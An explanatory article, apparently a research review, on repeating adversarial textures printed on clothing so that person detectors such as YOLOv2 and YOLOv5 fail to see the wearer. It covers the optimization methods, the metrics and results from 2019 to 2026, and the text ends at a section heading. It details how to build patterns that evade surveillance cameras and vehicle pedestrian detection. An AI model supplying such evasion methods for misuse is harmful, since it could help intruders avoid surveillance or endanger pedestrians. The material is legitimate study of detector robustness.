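# Repeating adversarial textures for clothing that hides its wearer from person detectors

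## Person detectors, adversarial patches and how an attack is scored

An adversarial texture is a printed pattern that covers a whole garment and makes image-recognition software fail to detect the wearer, though people can still see them. Researchers compute these patterns by repeatedly testing them against the software and adjusting them. Some build the pattern from a small unit that repeats across the cloth, so that it should work whichever part a tailor cuts or a camera captures. These textures developed from the adversarial patch, which is a single printed image of fixed size that a person holds up or wears on the chest. A patch is much less effective when the camera captures it from the side or captures only part of it, and repeating the pattern is an attempt to fix that.

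These attacks target person detectors, models that draw boxes around the people in an image and give each box a confidence score. Driverless cars, robots and surveillance cameras all use real-time detectors. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) warned of intruders who walk past a security camera undetected behind a piece of cardboard. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) adds the risk that an autonomous vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian, and also notes that a patch can protect its wearer's privacy. Engineers can use the same patterns to test detectors.

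### From an image to a short list of boxes

Most early experiments attacked YOLOv2, a detector that processes the whole image in a single pass. Its network reduces the image to a grid 32 times coarser, and each grid cell proposes five boxes. A 416 by 416 pixel image therefore becomes a 13 by 13 grid and yields 845 candidate boxes. Each candidate has a position, a width and height, an "objectness" score (the probability that the box contains any object) and a class score for every kind of object the detector was trained to recognize. Faster R-CNN, the other common target, works in two stages. It first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them.

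The software has to discard nearly all the candidate boxes. Several usually cover the same person, so most detectors apply non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box in an overlapping group and deletes the rest. Recent models can skip this step. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that by default returns at most 300 boxes per image, with duplicates already removed. Every design still uses a confidence threshold. If the operator sets it at 0.5, the detector keeps a box that scores 0.9 and discards one that scores 0.3.

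*Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the attack as lowering the boxes' scores so that the detector's own threshold filters them out. The pattern must do this to every box on the person, since one remaining box counts as a detection, but it doesn't have to make the detector mistake the person for a dog or a chair.

### The cardboard patch of 2019

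Thys and colleagues set out the method that later work has kept adapting. They ran YOLOv2 on the Inria data set of pedestrian photographs to find the people. They pasted a patch, initially random noise, onto the middle of each person and fed the altered photographs back into the detector. Then they took the highest remaining score and computed its gradient, which is how much the score would rise or fall with a small change to each pixel of the patch. Gradient descent moves every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the score, and the cycle repeats with the updated patch. The detector's parameters stay fixed throughout.

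A patch that works on the exact pixels of a photograph may fail once someone has printed and filmed it, because the light, the angle and the camera all alter it. The remedy, Expectation over Transformation (EoT), comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Applied to a patch $P$, it replaces the score on one image with the average score over many random changes:

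$$\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\,[\,f(x, t(P))\,]$$

Here $x$ is a photograph, $t$ is a randomly drawn change and $f$ is the detector's score for the person. The optimizer draws new changes at every step, which prevents it from producing a pattern that works under only one of them. Athalye and colleagues used the method to colour a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Thys and colleagues rotated their patch by up to 20 degrees each way, rescaled it, added noise and varied brightness and contrast. Athalye and colleagues also report that a pattern made to withstand a wider range of changes must generally differ more from the original image.

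Two penalties keep the result printable. The non-printability score pushes each pixel towards a colour that a printer can produce. Total variation (TV) punishes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. If $d$ is the difference in value between a pixel and the one below it, and $r$ the difference between that pixel and the one to its right, the penalty for a patch $P$ is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P) = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \sqrt{d^2 + r^2}$$

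For a row of four pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1, the total difference between neighbouring pixels is 3. For 0, 0, 1, 1 it is 1. Penalizing this total therefore favours broad areas of colour over fine speckle. This suits real cameras, because Bagley and colleagues point out that a camera far from the patch blends neighbouring colours and loses the fine detail first.

Thys and colleagues tried lowering the detector's class score, its objectness score, and the product of the two. Lowering the class score tended to push the detector towards some other class, and one patch made by lowering the product looked like a teddy bear. Lowering objectness alone worked best. In digitally altered photographs, at a threshold of 0.4, it reduced the detector's recall, the share of people it finds, to 26.46%, against 87.14% for a patch of random noise. The baseline recall is 100% by construction, because the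 researchers took the detector's own boxes on the clean photographs as the correct answers. For the printed cardboard patch, about 40 cm on a side, they offered video footage and their judgement that it worked "quite well" if the person held it in the right place.

### The T-shirt of 2020

Cardboard is stiff and cloth is not. In 2020 Xu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, added the missing piece, a model of wrinkles. They printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filmed a moving person in it and tracked the corners of the squares from frame to frame. To these tracked points they fitted a thin plate spline (TPS), a smooth warp that gives the displacement of any point $p = (\varphi, \psi)$ on the cloth:

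$$\Delta(p) = a_0 + a_1\varphi + a_2\psi + \sum_i c_i\,U(\lVert \hat p_i - p\rVert), \qquad U(r)=r^2\log r$$

The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole image. The sum bends it locally around the tracked points $\hat p_i$. During optimization, the pattern went through random warps of this kind and the usual changes in lighting, scale and noise.

Against YOLOv2, the finished pattern succeeded in 74% of digital test frames and in 57% of frames when people wore the printed shirt, compared with 48% and 37% without the warps. Xu and colleagues also tested the method of Thys and colleagues on their own footage, printing its pattern at the same size, and it succeeded in 24% and 18% of frames. Hu and colleagues later used the same ingredients (EoT, TPS and total variation) in the first stage of making their repeating texture.

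### White-box attacks and transfer

All of this needs the detector's gradients, and so full access to its internals. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, call that a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the detector's outputs. A person on the street rarely knows which detector a camera uses, so they depend on transfer, the effect of a pattern on a detector it wasn't optimized for.

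Early patches transferred poorly to detectors they were not optimized for. Thys and colleagues said this of their own patch when used against Faster R-CNN. An online shop began selling T-shirts with the patch less than a week after their paper appeared, but the Google researcher David Ha called the print useless against any system that did not run a variant of YOLOv2 (Peng, 2019). In digital tests by Xu and colleagues, shirts optimized for one of two detectors succeeded against the other in only 10% to 13% of frames.

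An attacker can optimize against several detectors at once. Xu and colleagues first minimized the average score of YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, and got success rates of 60% and 32%, respectively. They then put more weight on whichever detector the attack was fooling less at the time, which brought the rates closer together, at 53% and 47%. This still requires white-box access to every detector used in the optimization, and success against any other detector depends on whether the attack transfers.

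### Choosing between fixed colours

Gradient descent takes small steps, and a choice between two dyes does not come in small steps. The difficulty matters for camouflage prints, which use a handful of fixed colours. The usual way around it is Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) introduced in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. Each option $i$ has a probability $\pi_i$, which the optimizer can adjust, and receives a random number $g_i$ from a fixed distribution. The formula then turns the options into a blend:

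$$y_i=\frac{\exp((\log \pi_i+g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\log \pi_j+g_j)/\tau)}$$

Suppose a spot on a jacket should be green with probability 0.6 or brown with probability 0.4, and the random draws are 0.2 for green and 0.9 for brown. Adding each draw to the natural log of its colour's probability gives −0.31 for green and −0.02 for brown, so brown wins. At a "temperature" $\tau$ of 1, the spot is 57% brown and 43% green, a mixture that is unsuitable for printing but has a usable gradient. At $\tau = 0.1$, the same draws give 95% brown. The optimizer starts at a high temperature and lowers it so that the mixtures approach single colours. In the "straight-through" variant, the image always shows only the winning colour, and the mixture is used only to compute the gradient. The same method can select tiles, the small units that make up a larger pattern, instead of colours.

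### Four ways to keep score

Every score depends on whether a predicted box fits the person. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this fit as the area two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high. A predicted box of the same size, shifted sideways by 20 pixels, shares 16,000 of the 24,000 pixels the two boxes cover together, so the IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 50 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.33. Most studies of adversarial clothing use a minimum IoU of 0.5, so the box shifted by 50 pixels would count as a miss even though the detector has plainly reacted to somebody. The choice of this minimum can therefore change a result.

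Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's accuracy over all confidence thresholds, and a lower AP means a stronger attack. Suppose a test set contains four people, and the detector's boxes, from highest to lowest score, are right, right, wrong and right, so one person is missed. The precision at each correct box is the share of boxes so far that are right, which gives 1, 1 and 0.75. The missed person counts as 0, and the average over the four people is an AP of 0.69. If the people then carry an adversarial pattern and the boxes become right, wrong and right, the precisions are 1 and 0.67, two people count as 0, and AP falls to 0.42.

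AP depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. If a pattern lowered the score of every correct box from 0.9 to 0.3, and all the false boxes scored lower still, AP would not change, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 would detect nobody. For clothes worn in front of a camera, researchers therefore tend to report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test images in which no sufficiently confident box matches the person. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), for instance, requires both confidence and IoU to be above 0.5. If 150 of 200 video frames contain no such box, the ASR is 75%.

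The ASR depends on the threshold. If the best matching boxes in three frames score 0.05, 0.35 and 0.85, the attack succeeds in one frame at a threshold of 0.3, in two at 0.5 and in all three at 0.9. Hu and colleagues address this by averaging the ASR over the thresholds 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, which gives the mean attack success rate (mASR). In this example, the attack succeeds at nine of the thresholds in the first frame, six in the second and one in the third, so the mASR is 16/27, or about 0.59.

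### Why the percentages do not form a league table

Studies differ in detector, data set, distance, camera angle and threshold, and sometimes in what they count as a success. Xu and colleagues set their threshold at 0.7 and, in their digital tests, counted a success only if the detector also found the person in ordinary clothes. Studies also calculate AP differently. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) computes it across several IoU limits, while Zhang and colleagues use one. Many later papers include the 2019 method as a comparison, so its results show how much the numbers can vary. The last line below comes from *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026), which tested the 2019 method on a computer-rendered person.

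| Study | Detector | Test of the 2019 method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | YOLOv2 | Pasted onto the middle of people in photographs | 73.5% of people missed |
| Hu and colleagues | YOLOv2 | Pasted onto people in photographs | AP 0.352, from 1.000 |
| Xu and colleagues | YOLOv2 | Printed on a T-shirt, worn by a moving person | ASR 18% |
| Wang and colleagues | YOLOv5 | Rendered person, varied angles, distances and weather | ASR 12.6% |

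Even the lowest of these figures overstates the patch's effect, because detectors miss people in awkward views even with no pattern present. *AdvScene* (2026), a study of how patches perform across viewpoints, therefore reports an "attack gain" that isolates the additional failures the patch causes. Wang and colleagues tested an unoptimized random camouflage print as a control. Its ASR was 12.8% overall, level with the 2019 patch, and reached 49.3% at a viewing angle of 90 degrees.

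## What happens when an existing patch is repeated across the cloth

The simplest way to cover a garment is to print copies of an existing patch edge to edge across the cloth, which requires no new optimization. Hu and colleagues did this with the cardboard patch of 2019 and the T-shirt pattern of 2020, copying both from the published papers. They named the results AdvPatchTile and AdvTshirtTile and used them as baselines for their own texture.

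Repeating a patch across the cloth is meant to solve what Hu and colleagues call the segment-missing problem. As a person turns away from the camera, a patch on the chest slides towards the edge of the visible body, and the camera records only a bent strip of it. Thys and colleagues did not train their 2019 patch for this; they rotated and rescaled it but always pasted it whole. Copies all over the shirt ensure that some of the pattern faces every camera, but a camera may still not capture a complete copy and may instead record the right half of one next to the left half of another. Hu and colleagues therefore expected tight tiling to only partly solve the problem.

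### How often a whole tile is in view

The answer depends on the size of the tile relative to the piece of cloth that the camera sees. Suppose the pattern starts again after a period $P$, and the camera sees a strip of width $w$, somewhere between $P$ and $2P$. The left edge of the strip falls a distance $u$ past the start of a tile, and every $u$ between 0 and $P$ is equally likely. The strip cuts that tile, so the first one that can be complete starts at $P-u$ from the left edge of the strip and ends at $2P-u$. It fits if $u$ is at least $2P-w$, which gives a chance of

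$$\frac{P-(2P-w)}{P}=\frac{w-P}{P}$$

The chance that the window holds a complete tile is 0 at $w=P$, because the window and tile would have to align exactly. It is one half at $w=1.5P$ and 1 at $w=2P$ or more. The cloth also repeats vertically, and if the vertical position is just as random, the two chances multiply. A square window 1.5 periods on a side therefore holds a complete tile only a quarter of the time. To raise the chance to 90%, the sides must be about 1.95 periods long.

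The same calculation gives the share of directions a person can face with a whole tile in view. If the torso is a cylinder one metre around, and only the cloth within 60 degrees of the point nearest the camera is flat enough to count, the usable strip is a third of the circumference, or 33 cm. A single patch 20 cm wide lies wholly inside the strip for 13% of directions. Five copies side by side go once around the body, and at least one lies wholly inside the strip for 67% of directions. Tiles 40 cm wide, the size of the 2019 cardboard patch, would never fit because they are wider than the strip.

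With 16 cm tiles, the strip would always contain a whole one, but each tile would cover fewer pixels in the camera's image. In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, Hu, Kung and colleagues pasted a patch onto people at several sizes and ran YOLOv4-tiny, a compact detector, on the results. AP was 0.173 at a scale of 0.2 relative to the person and 0.746 at half that scale, so the attack lost most of its effect. However, they used one patch per person, and four half-size copies in the same space might work better than one.

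### Random cuts pasted onto photographs

Hu and colleagues used YOLOv2 and the Inria photographs to measure how much cutting weakens the patches. They cut pieces from the tiled patterns at random positions and pasted them onto people in the usual way. They pasted the original patches whole.

The whole 2019 patch brought AP down to 0.352, but random cuts of AdvPatchTile left it at 0.827. For the T-shirt pattern, AP was 0.744 with the whole patch and 0.844 with random cuts of AdvTshirtTile. Relative to a texture of repeated random colours, which gave 0.963, the cuts kept about 22% of the 2019 patch's effect and 54% of the T-shirt pattern's. The T-shirt pattern had less effect to lose, because Xu and colleagues had optimized it on their own footage and even the whole patch was weak on these photographs. Hu and colleagues also made a new patch with the published code for the 2019 patch, and it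 scored 0.378, close to the original's 0.352, so chance differences between patches don't explain why the 2019 pattern lost so much of its effect.

If the random cuts were the size of one tile, the damage came from rearranging the pattern. A cut exactly one period wide and high contains every part of the tile once, but the tile's right edge may end up in the middle with its left edge beside it. On average, the largest unbroken piece still covers 56% of the tile (three quarters of its width times three quarters of its height), so it isn't obvious why cutting does so much damage.

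Hu and colleagues also moved the cut sideways in steps. At a "shifting ratio" of 0, the cut matched the original patch exactly, and at 1 it contained none of the original. The single patch became less effective as the ratio rose. Tiling it reduced this loss but did not eliminate it. Shifting a tiled pattern by one full period brings the next copy into place, so the worst results should come at shifts in between. A tile optimized for random cuts stayed effective at every shift and scored 0.362 in the random-cut test. A repeating pattern can therefore survive cutting, though perhaps not if the patch was optimized only as a whole.

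Other patches are also sensitive to missing pieces. When Hu, Kung and colleagues hid random parts of a finished patch, the AP of YOLOv4-tiny rose from 0.09 to 0.35. Training a patch with parts hidden did not help, as the AP was 0.37 in the same test. The researchers suspect that the image generator they used to keep the patch natural-looking restricted the possible patterns too much to produce one that could withstand such changes.

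Moving the complete patch away from its usual place on the body also raised AP to 0.30 on its own. The window calculation ignores position, so it counts a whole tile on the hip the same as one in the middle of the chest, although the detector may respond to them quite differently.

### Tiled T-shirts on a turning person

The tiled patterns did better than the single patches on film. Hu and colleagues filmed three people turning slowly two metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors, and took 192 frames for each garment. The single-patch shirts worked when the wearer faced the camera but lost their effect as the wearer turned. The tiled shirts had some effect from many directions, but their mASR stayed below 0.5 at almost every angle.

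This is compatible with the result on photographs, where the single patch had the best conditions because it was always whole and in full view. The film included all the angles from which the camera could see little or none of the patch. The tiled shirts also had more printed pattern, so the filmed comparison changes both how much of the shirt the pattern covers and how the pattern is cut.

The improvement barely shows in AP. Over the filmed frames, AP was 0.995 for the shirt with the single 2019 patch and 0.996 for AdvPatchTile. It was 1.000 for the T-shirt pattern and 0.952 for AdvTshirtTile. AP does not change when confidence drops but the boxes stay in the same order. The tiled shirts mostly lowered the detector's confidence in the person, but it still ranked the person above its false alarms. Whether such a shirt hides anybody therefore depends on where the operator sets the confidence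 threshold.

### Covering a whole outfit in 2026

Tiling looks far better in a test from August 2026. Wang and colleagues rendered a person in a shirt and trousers against street backgrounds in sun, rain, dusk and darkness, at various distances and angles. They ran YOLOv5 on 1,216 such images. They tested five existing patterns, both as published and repeated over all the clothing.

Two of the five are the 2019 patch, which Wang and colleagues call AdvPatch, and AdvTexture, the pattern that Hu and colleagues optimized for random cuts. The third, NatPatch, is the natural-looking patch by Hu, Kung and colleagues. The fourth, from *T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), is designed to transfer from one detector to many others. The fifth, AdvReal, is a recent clothing patch trained on both flat photographs and rendered 3D people.

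| Pattern | ASR as published | ASR repeated over the outfit |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 12.6% | 62.1% |
| NatPatch | 37.7% | 66.7% |
| AdvTexture | 39.1% | 96.9% |
| T-SEA | 41.2% | 94.6% |
| AdvReal | 72.5% | 97.2% |

Repetition raised the ASR of every pattern by between 25 and 58 percentage points. The reported variation for any one figure is under 3 points, too small to account for these increases. Covering the clothes in a busy print does not explain them either, because the random camouflage control covered the same clothes and reached only 12.8%. A repeated tile of random colours would have been a closer control, since camouflage has larger and plainer shapes than most of these patches.

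Much of the gain from repetition probably comes from views in which a single patch has no effect. In a breakdown by angle, the unrepeated AdvReal patch succeeded in 80.8% of images from the front and 90.7% from behind, but in only 46.6% from the side (90 degrees), where the control scored 49.3%. The images in this breakdown seem to be harder for the detector than those used for the table, since the control scores above its earlier 12.8% at every angle and distance. AdvReal and the control can still be compared at the same angle.

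Hu and colleagues designed AdvTexture to cover a garment, but its low starting score of 39.1% comes from a test in which it didn't. The 96.9% in the right-hand column comes from conditions closer to its intended use.

#### Why some patches tile better than others

When repeated, AdvPatch and NatPatch stay below 70%, while the other three patterns exceed 94%. Differences in training may explain the gap. In some training images, Huang and colleagues covered a randomly placed square of the patch with a uniform value, a method they call patch cutout. They introduced it to improve transfer, arguing that it keeps the attack from depending too much on one area of the patch. A pattern that works with a square missing may also work with a seam running through it. AdvReal's training also hid parts of the patch, and Hu and colleagues trained AdvTexture on random cuts. The training of AdvPatch and NatPatch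 included no similar step.

Five patterns are too few to settle the question, especially since they differ in many other ways. For example, Huang and colleagues also changed how the learning rate falls during optimization, and they trained with a smaller patch so that it would learn broad patterns that survive rescaling. Hu, Kung and colleagues got no benefit from hiding parts of NatPatch during training. A direct test would use the same method to train one patch with cutout and one without, then tile both.

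#### Misses that still leave a box on the screen

An attack can count as successful even when the detector still draws boxes. Wang and colleagues also report precision, which was only 8.4% for the repeated AdvReal pattern. Together with a recall of 2.8%, this implies about 3 correct and 30 wrong boxes for every 100 wearers. The same calculation for the repeated AdvPatch gives 38 correct boxes and 2 wrong ones. A wrong box may lie on the wearer's leg or include a large area of pavement, and a guard watching the screen would still notice it. AdvReal has a much higher ASR than AdvPatch, but part of the difference may come from badly placed boxes.

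### Separating the cost of cutting from the gain in area

Tiling sharply weakened the 2019 patch in Hu and colleagues' 2022 test on photographs, but made it about five times as successful on Wang and colleagues' rendered outfit in 2026. Both results can be right because the experiments changed different things. Hu and colleagues pasted the whole patch and the random cuts onto people in the same way, with the same amount of print on each person, so the rise in AP from 0.352 to 0.827 measures how much cutting weakened the patch. Wang and colleagues went from a patch to a full outfit, which added seams but also much more pattern.

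Repeating a patch across a shirt and trousers covers several times the area of a single patch. The usual sizing rule, as given by Zhang and colleagues, makes the side of a single patch 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's bounding box. In a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, the patch is about 45 pixels on each side and covers a tenth of the box. Enlarging a patch has a strong effect even without repetition. In the experiment by Hu, Kung and colleagues, AP fell from 0.173 to 0.016 when the scale of a single patch rose from 0.2 to 0.3.

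The window calculation supports this. A cut the size of one tile has $w=P$, so the chance of a complete tile is 0. On a full outfit, the camera may see two or more periods in each direction, depending on tile size, and then it always records at least one complete tile. The photograph test is thus close to the worst case for tiling. It shows that a finished patch doesn't stay effective when it is cut and rejoined at random, which matters if the wearer is half hidden behind a car or if the tiles are nearly as wide as the body. It cannot predict how a shirt with many small tiles will perform.

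For someone choosing between one patch and an all-over print, the 2026 test is the more useful of the two, and it clearly favours the all-over print. But it can't show how much of the advantage comes from repetition. That would require comparing the repeated pattern with a non-repeating one of the same size, made with the same method and the same freedom of colour and shape. The closest match in Wang and colleagues' comparison is a camouflage print fitted to the garment without repetition, which reached 73.6%. That print also had to pass for camouflage, so its lower score is weak evidence about repetition. In addition, three repeated patterns already succeed in 95% to 97% of images, so a non-repeating pattern could beat them by only a few points, however much stronger it was. Harder conditions, such as greater distances or a partly hidden wearer, would show the differences more clearly.

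The comparison does show how much the choice of tile matters when the patterns cover the same area. Repeated over the same clothes, the 2019 patch reached 62.1% and AdvTexture 96.9%. Some of that gap may reflect transfer between detectors, since Thys and colleagues optimized their patch for YOLOv2 and the test used YOLOv5. But AdvTexture had also done better in the random-cut test on YOLOv2, the detector both patterns were made for, with an AP of 0.362 against 0.827 for the tiled patch.

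## How AdvTexture makes every cut of the cloth adversarial

Cutting can ruin a finished patch, so Hu and colleagues optimized the cuts themselves. They designed AdvTexture so that any piece of the cloth a tailor cuts or a camera captures should work against the detector by itself. They considered modelling the wearer and the garment in 3D and rendering them from every side, but 3D models reproduce the folds of real cloth poorly, and an earlier attack that wrapped logos around 3D bodies had worked less well on bodies outside its training set.

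Hu and colleagues settled on a method called the Toroidal-Cropping-based Expandable Generative Attack (TC-EGA). In the first stage, they train a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into patterns, until its patterns tend to fool the detector. In the second, they freeze the generator and search for a small block of input numbers that gives a strong adversarial texture when the block is repeated in all directions. They released their code in April 2022 under a licence that lets anyone reuse it.

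### An energy for every piece

Stage one begins by giving every possible piece of cloth $\tilde\tau$ an energy, a number that is low if the piece is effective and smooth:

$$U(\tilde\tau)=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(U_{\text{obj}}+\alpha\,U_{\text{TV}}\right)$$

$U_{\text{obj}}$ is the detector's average confidence in its boxes after the piece is placed on people in photographs. Before placement, the piece goes through the same kinds of random changes (EoT) and warps (TPS) as the 2020 T-shirt pattern. $U_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation, here the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much smoothness counts, and $\beta$ scales the whole expression.

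Thys and colleagues lowered the highest score in the image. Lowering the average is a weaker goal, because the average can fall while one box keeps a high score, and one such box is enough for a detection.

Hu and colleagues then turn energies into probabilities, so that better pieces are more likely:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(\tilde\tau)=\frac{e^{-U(\tilde\tau)}}{Z}$$

Suppose the sum in brackets is 0.2 for one piece and 0.5 for another. The better piece is then 1.35 times as probable as the other with $\beta=1$, and 20 times as probable with $\beta=0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore concentrates the distribution on the strongest pieces, much as a low temperature does in Gumbel-softmax.

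The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would require adding up $e^{-U}$ over all possible pieces, which is impractical because a piece of 324 by 324 pixels in three colours consists of 314,928 numbers. The generator avoids this sum by converting a latent variable $z$, an array of random numbers from a normal distribution, directly into a piece of cloth.

### Keeping the generator varied

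Training should make the distribution $q$ of the generator's outputs resemble $p_{\text{adv}}$. Hu and colleagues measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical. For this choice of $p_{\text{adv}}$, it splits into three terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{adv}})=\mathbb{E}_{q}[U]-H(q)+\log Z$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy of the outputs, a measure of how varied they are. Because $\log Z$ is the same for every generator, training only has to lower the average energy and raise the entropy.

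An example with only two good pieces shows why variety needs its own term. If both have the same energy and all others are useless, $p_{\text{adv}}$ gives each of the two a probability of one half. A generator that always produces the same one has the best possible average energy, but its divergence from $p_{\text{adv}}$ is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, compared with 0 for a generator that produces each half the time.

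Entropy is also hard to compute for images, so the method uses the mutual information between $z$ and the piece instead, which measures how much one can learn from the piece about the numbers that produced it. Mutual information equals the entropy of the pieces minus the uncertainty about a piece that remains once $z$ is known. The generator always turns the same $z$ into the same piece, so the remaining uncertainty is constant and can be ignored. Hu and colleagues note in a footnote that this constant is zero for discrete values and infinite for continuous ones, so the substitution is only straightforward if pixels have a limited number of levels, as they do in a stored image.

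To estimate the mutual information, they train a second network, $T$, alongside the generator. It receives a piece and a latent variable and returns a score, which should be high if the two belong together and low if they do not. The quantity to maximize is

$$\mathcal{I}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[-\mathrm{sp}(-T)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\big[\mathrm{sp}(T)\big],\qquad \mathrm{sp}(t)=\log(1+e^{t})$$

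If the generator produced the same piece for every input, no network could distinguish matched pairs from mismatched ones. The best score would then be 0 for every pair, which gives $\mathcal{I}=-1.39$. If the pieces differ enough for $T$ to return 3 for matched pairs and −3 for mismatched ones, $\mathcal{I}$ rises to −0.10.

This estimator comes from Deep InfoMax, a method for learning image representations. It measures dependence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence rather than the divergence that defines mutual information, so the first theorem in the AdvTexture paper is a little too strong in describing minimizing $\mathbb{E}_q[U]-\mathcal{I}$ as equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence. For training, $\mathcal{I}$ only needs to rise as the pieces become easier to trace back to their inputs.

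The generator's output needs to vary for practical as well as theoretical reasons. The generator builds its output from a grid of input cells, applying the same weights everywhere. If it ignored the random numbers, it would print the same small motif in every cell, and stage two would have no alternatives to choose from.

### Why every position has the same odds

The TC-EGA generator is expandable, meaning it can produce an image of any size, whereas most image generators of the time turned a single list of numbers into an image of fixed size. Its input is a grid in which every cell holds 128 numbers. All seven of its layers are convolutional, so each layer slides one small set of weights across the whole grid, and a larger grid produces a larger picture with no further training. Hu and colleagues train it on 9 by 9 grids, which yield pieces of 324 by 324 pixels.

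The design had a precedent in computer graphics. In *Texture Synthesis with Spatial Generative Adversarial Networks*, Jetchev, Bergmann and Vollgraf (2016) trained a fully convolutional generator on photographs of textures, such as stones or city blocks seen from a satellite. They pointed out that if every input cell receives independent random numbers from the same distribution, the output has the same statistics everywhere.

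Hu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for pieces of cloth. Their second theorem is that two identical generators produce identically distributed outputs if their inputs have the same distribution. They then treat the part of the network that produces the piece at position $(i,j)$ as a small generator. These small generators are identical because the weights are the same across the sheet. Their inputs have the same distribution because the random numbers are independent. The distribution of pieces therefore does not depend on $i$ or $j$. The proof is by induction, one layer at a time.

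A one-dimensional example makes the argument concrete. Let the input be a row of independent random numbers with variance 1, and let each output be the number at that position plus half of each neighbour:

$$t_k=\tfrac12 z_{k-1}+z_k+\tfrac12 z_{k+1}$$

The variance of $t_k$ is $\tfrac14+1+\tfrac14=1.5$ at every position $k$ in the row. The values differ from place to place, but their distribution is the same everywhere. Similarly, the theorem means that if training makes pieces of cloth effective on average at one position, they are equally effective on average at all the others, though it doesn't guarantee that every piece is effective. A small generator is therefore enough for a large cloth.

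#### What happens at the borders

The argument fails at the two ends of the row, where each number has only one neighbour. If the network fills the gap with a zero, the variance of the output there is $\tfrac14+1=1.25$ instead of 1.5. The proof excludes this case with the phrase "Ignoring the boundary conditions" and ends with a remark that every layer needs zero padding, a rim of zeros around the grid, to avoid trouble at the boundary. Padding keeps the output from shrinking, but it also makes the edge statistically different from the middle.

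Researchers generating 3D textures have met the same difficulty. *On Demand Solid Texture Synthesis Using Deep 3D Networks* (2020) notes that separately generated samples join perfectly only if the convolutions use no padding. The network then needs extra input around the sample, and generating a single voxel, the 3D equivalent of a pixel, requires 9,380 random values. *Generating 3D structures from a 2D slice with GAN-based dimensionality expansion* (2021) shows that zero padding leaves less information near the edges of the output.

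Trimming the edges of a large sheet removes the effects of padding. The training pieces are small, though, so padding may affect much of their area. In the five-layer network of Jetchev and colleagues, each input cell corresponds to 32 pixels but influences an area 125 pixels wide, and they trim two cells' worth of pixels from each side to get clean tiles. If padding reaches as far in the TC-EGA generator, it leaves only the middle 5 by 5 cells of a 9 by 9 grid unaffected, or 31% of the area. Most of each training piece would then resemble the edge of a cloth more than its interior.

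#### Shifts smaller than a cell

The theorem is also meant to cover shifts of a single pixel, but for those shifts the proof does not quite match the network. The proof treats every layer as a convolution that keeps the resolution of its input, whereas the real generator enlarges a 9 by 9 grid to 324 by 324 pixels. When a layer enlarges a grid, pixels at different places within a cell receive different combinations of weights. The distribution is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only for shifts by whole cells.

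In one experiment in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019), a network drew building facades from simple label maps, and sliding the map sideways visibly changed the pattern of the windows. Smoothing in the layers that shrink or enlarge the image made the windows more stable. In AdvTexture, this sensitivity to shifts would make a cut starting in the middle of a cell slightly better or worse than one starting at its edge.

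### Reading a 4 by 4 tile in a loop

After stage one of TC-EGA, the generator can cover a garment with a pattern that never repeats, but pieces of that pattern are effective only on average. Hu and colleagues therefore optimize the generator's input as well. Optimizing the input for a whole cloth would be difficult because the cloth has no fixed size, and even a sheet of 40 by 40 cells has 204,800 input numbers. They instead optimize a tile of 4 by 4 cells, which has 2,048 numbers, and repeat it, mainly to make the search small enough.

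The generator still needs an input of 9 by 9 cells, and toroidal cropping supplies it from the 4 by 4 tile. At every step, the program picks a random starting row $r$ and column $c$ and reads onwards, returning to the opposite edge whenever it reaches the end of the tile:

$$z_{\text{sample}}[a,b]=z_{\text{local}}\big[(r+a)\bmod 4,\;(c+b)\bmod 4\big],\qquad a,b=0,1,\dots,8$$

"Mod 4" means the remainder after division by 4. If $r=2$, the nine rows of the sample are rows 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1 and 2 of the tile. The name comes from the torus, the surface of a ring. Joining the top edge of a flat tile to the bottom makes a tube, and joining the tube's ends makes a ring, on which a cut can run in any direction without meeting an edge.

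In this example, row 2 appears three times and the other rows twice. The columns follow the same rule, so each of the 16 cells appears four, six or nine times in the sample, and every step adjusts the whole tile. The frozen generator turns the sample into a piece of texture, which is placed on people in the photographs. The gradient of the energy then passes back through the detector and the generator to the tile's 2,048 numbers. This stage drops the mutual-information term because only the strength of the attack matters here.

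To make the cloth, Hu and colleagues repeat the finished tile as often as needed, run the resulting grid through the generator and print the output on polyester. Each input cell influences pixels beyond its own area, so the pattern continues smoothly across the joins. Jetchev and colleagues had already made seamless graphics tiles by repeating the input noise at the edges. TC-EGA also searches for the repeated numbers that work best against a detector.

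#### How large the repeat is in pixels

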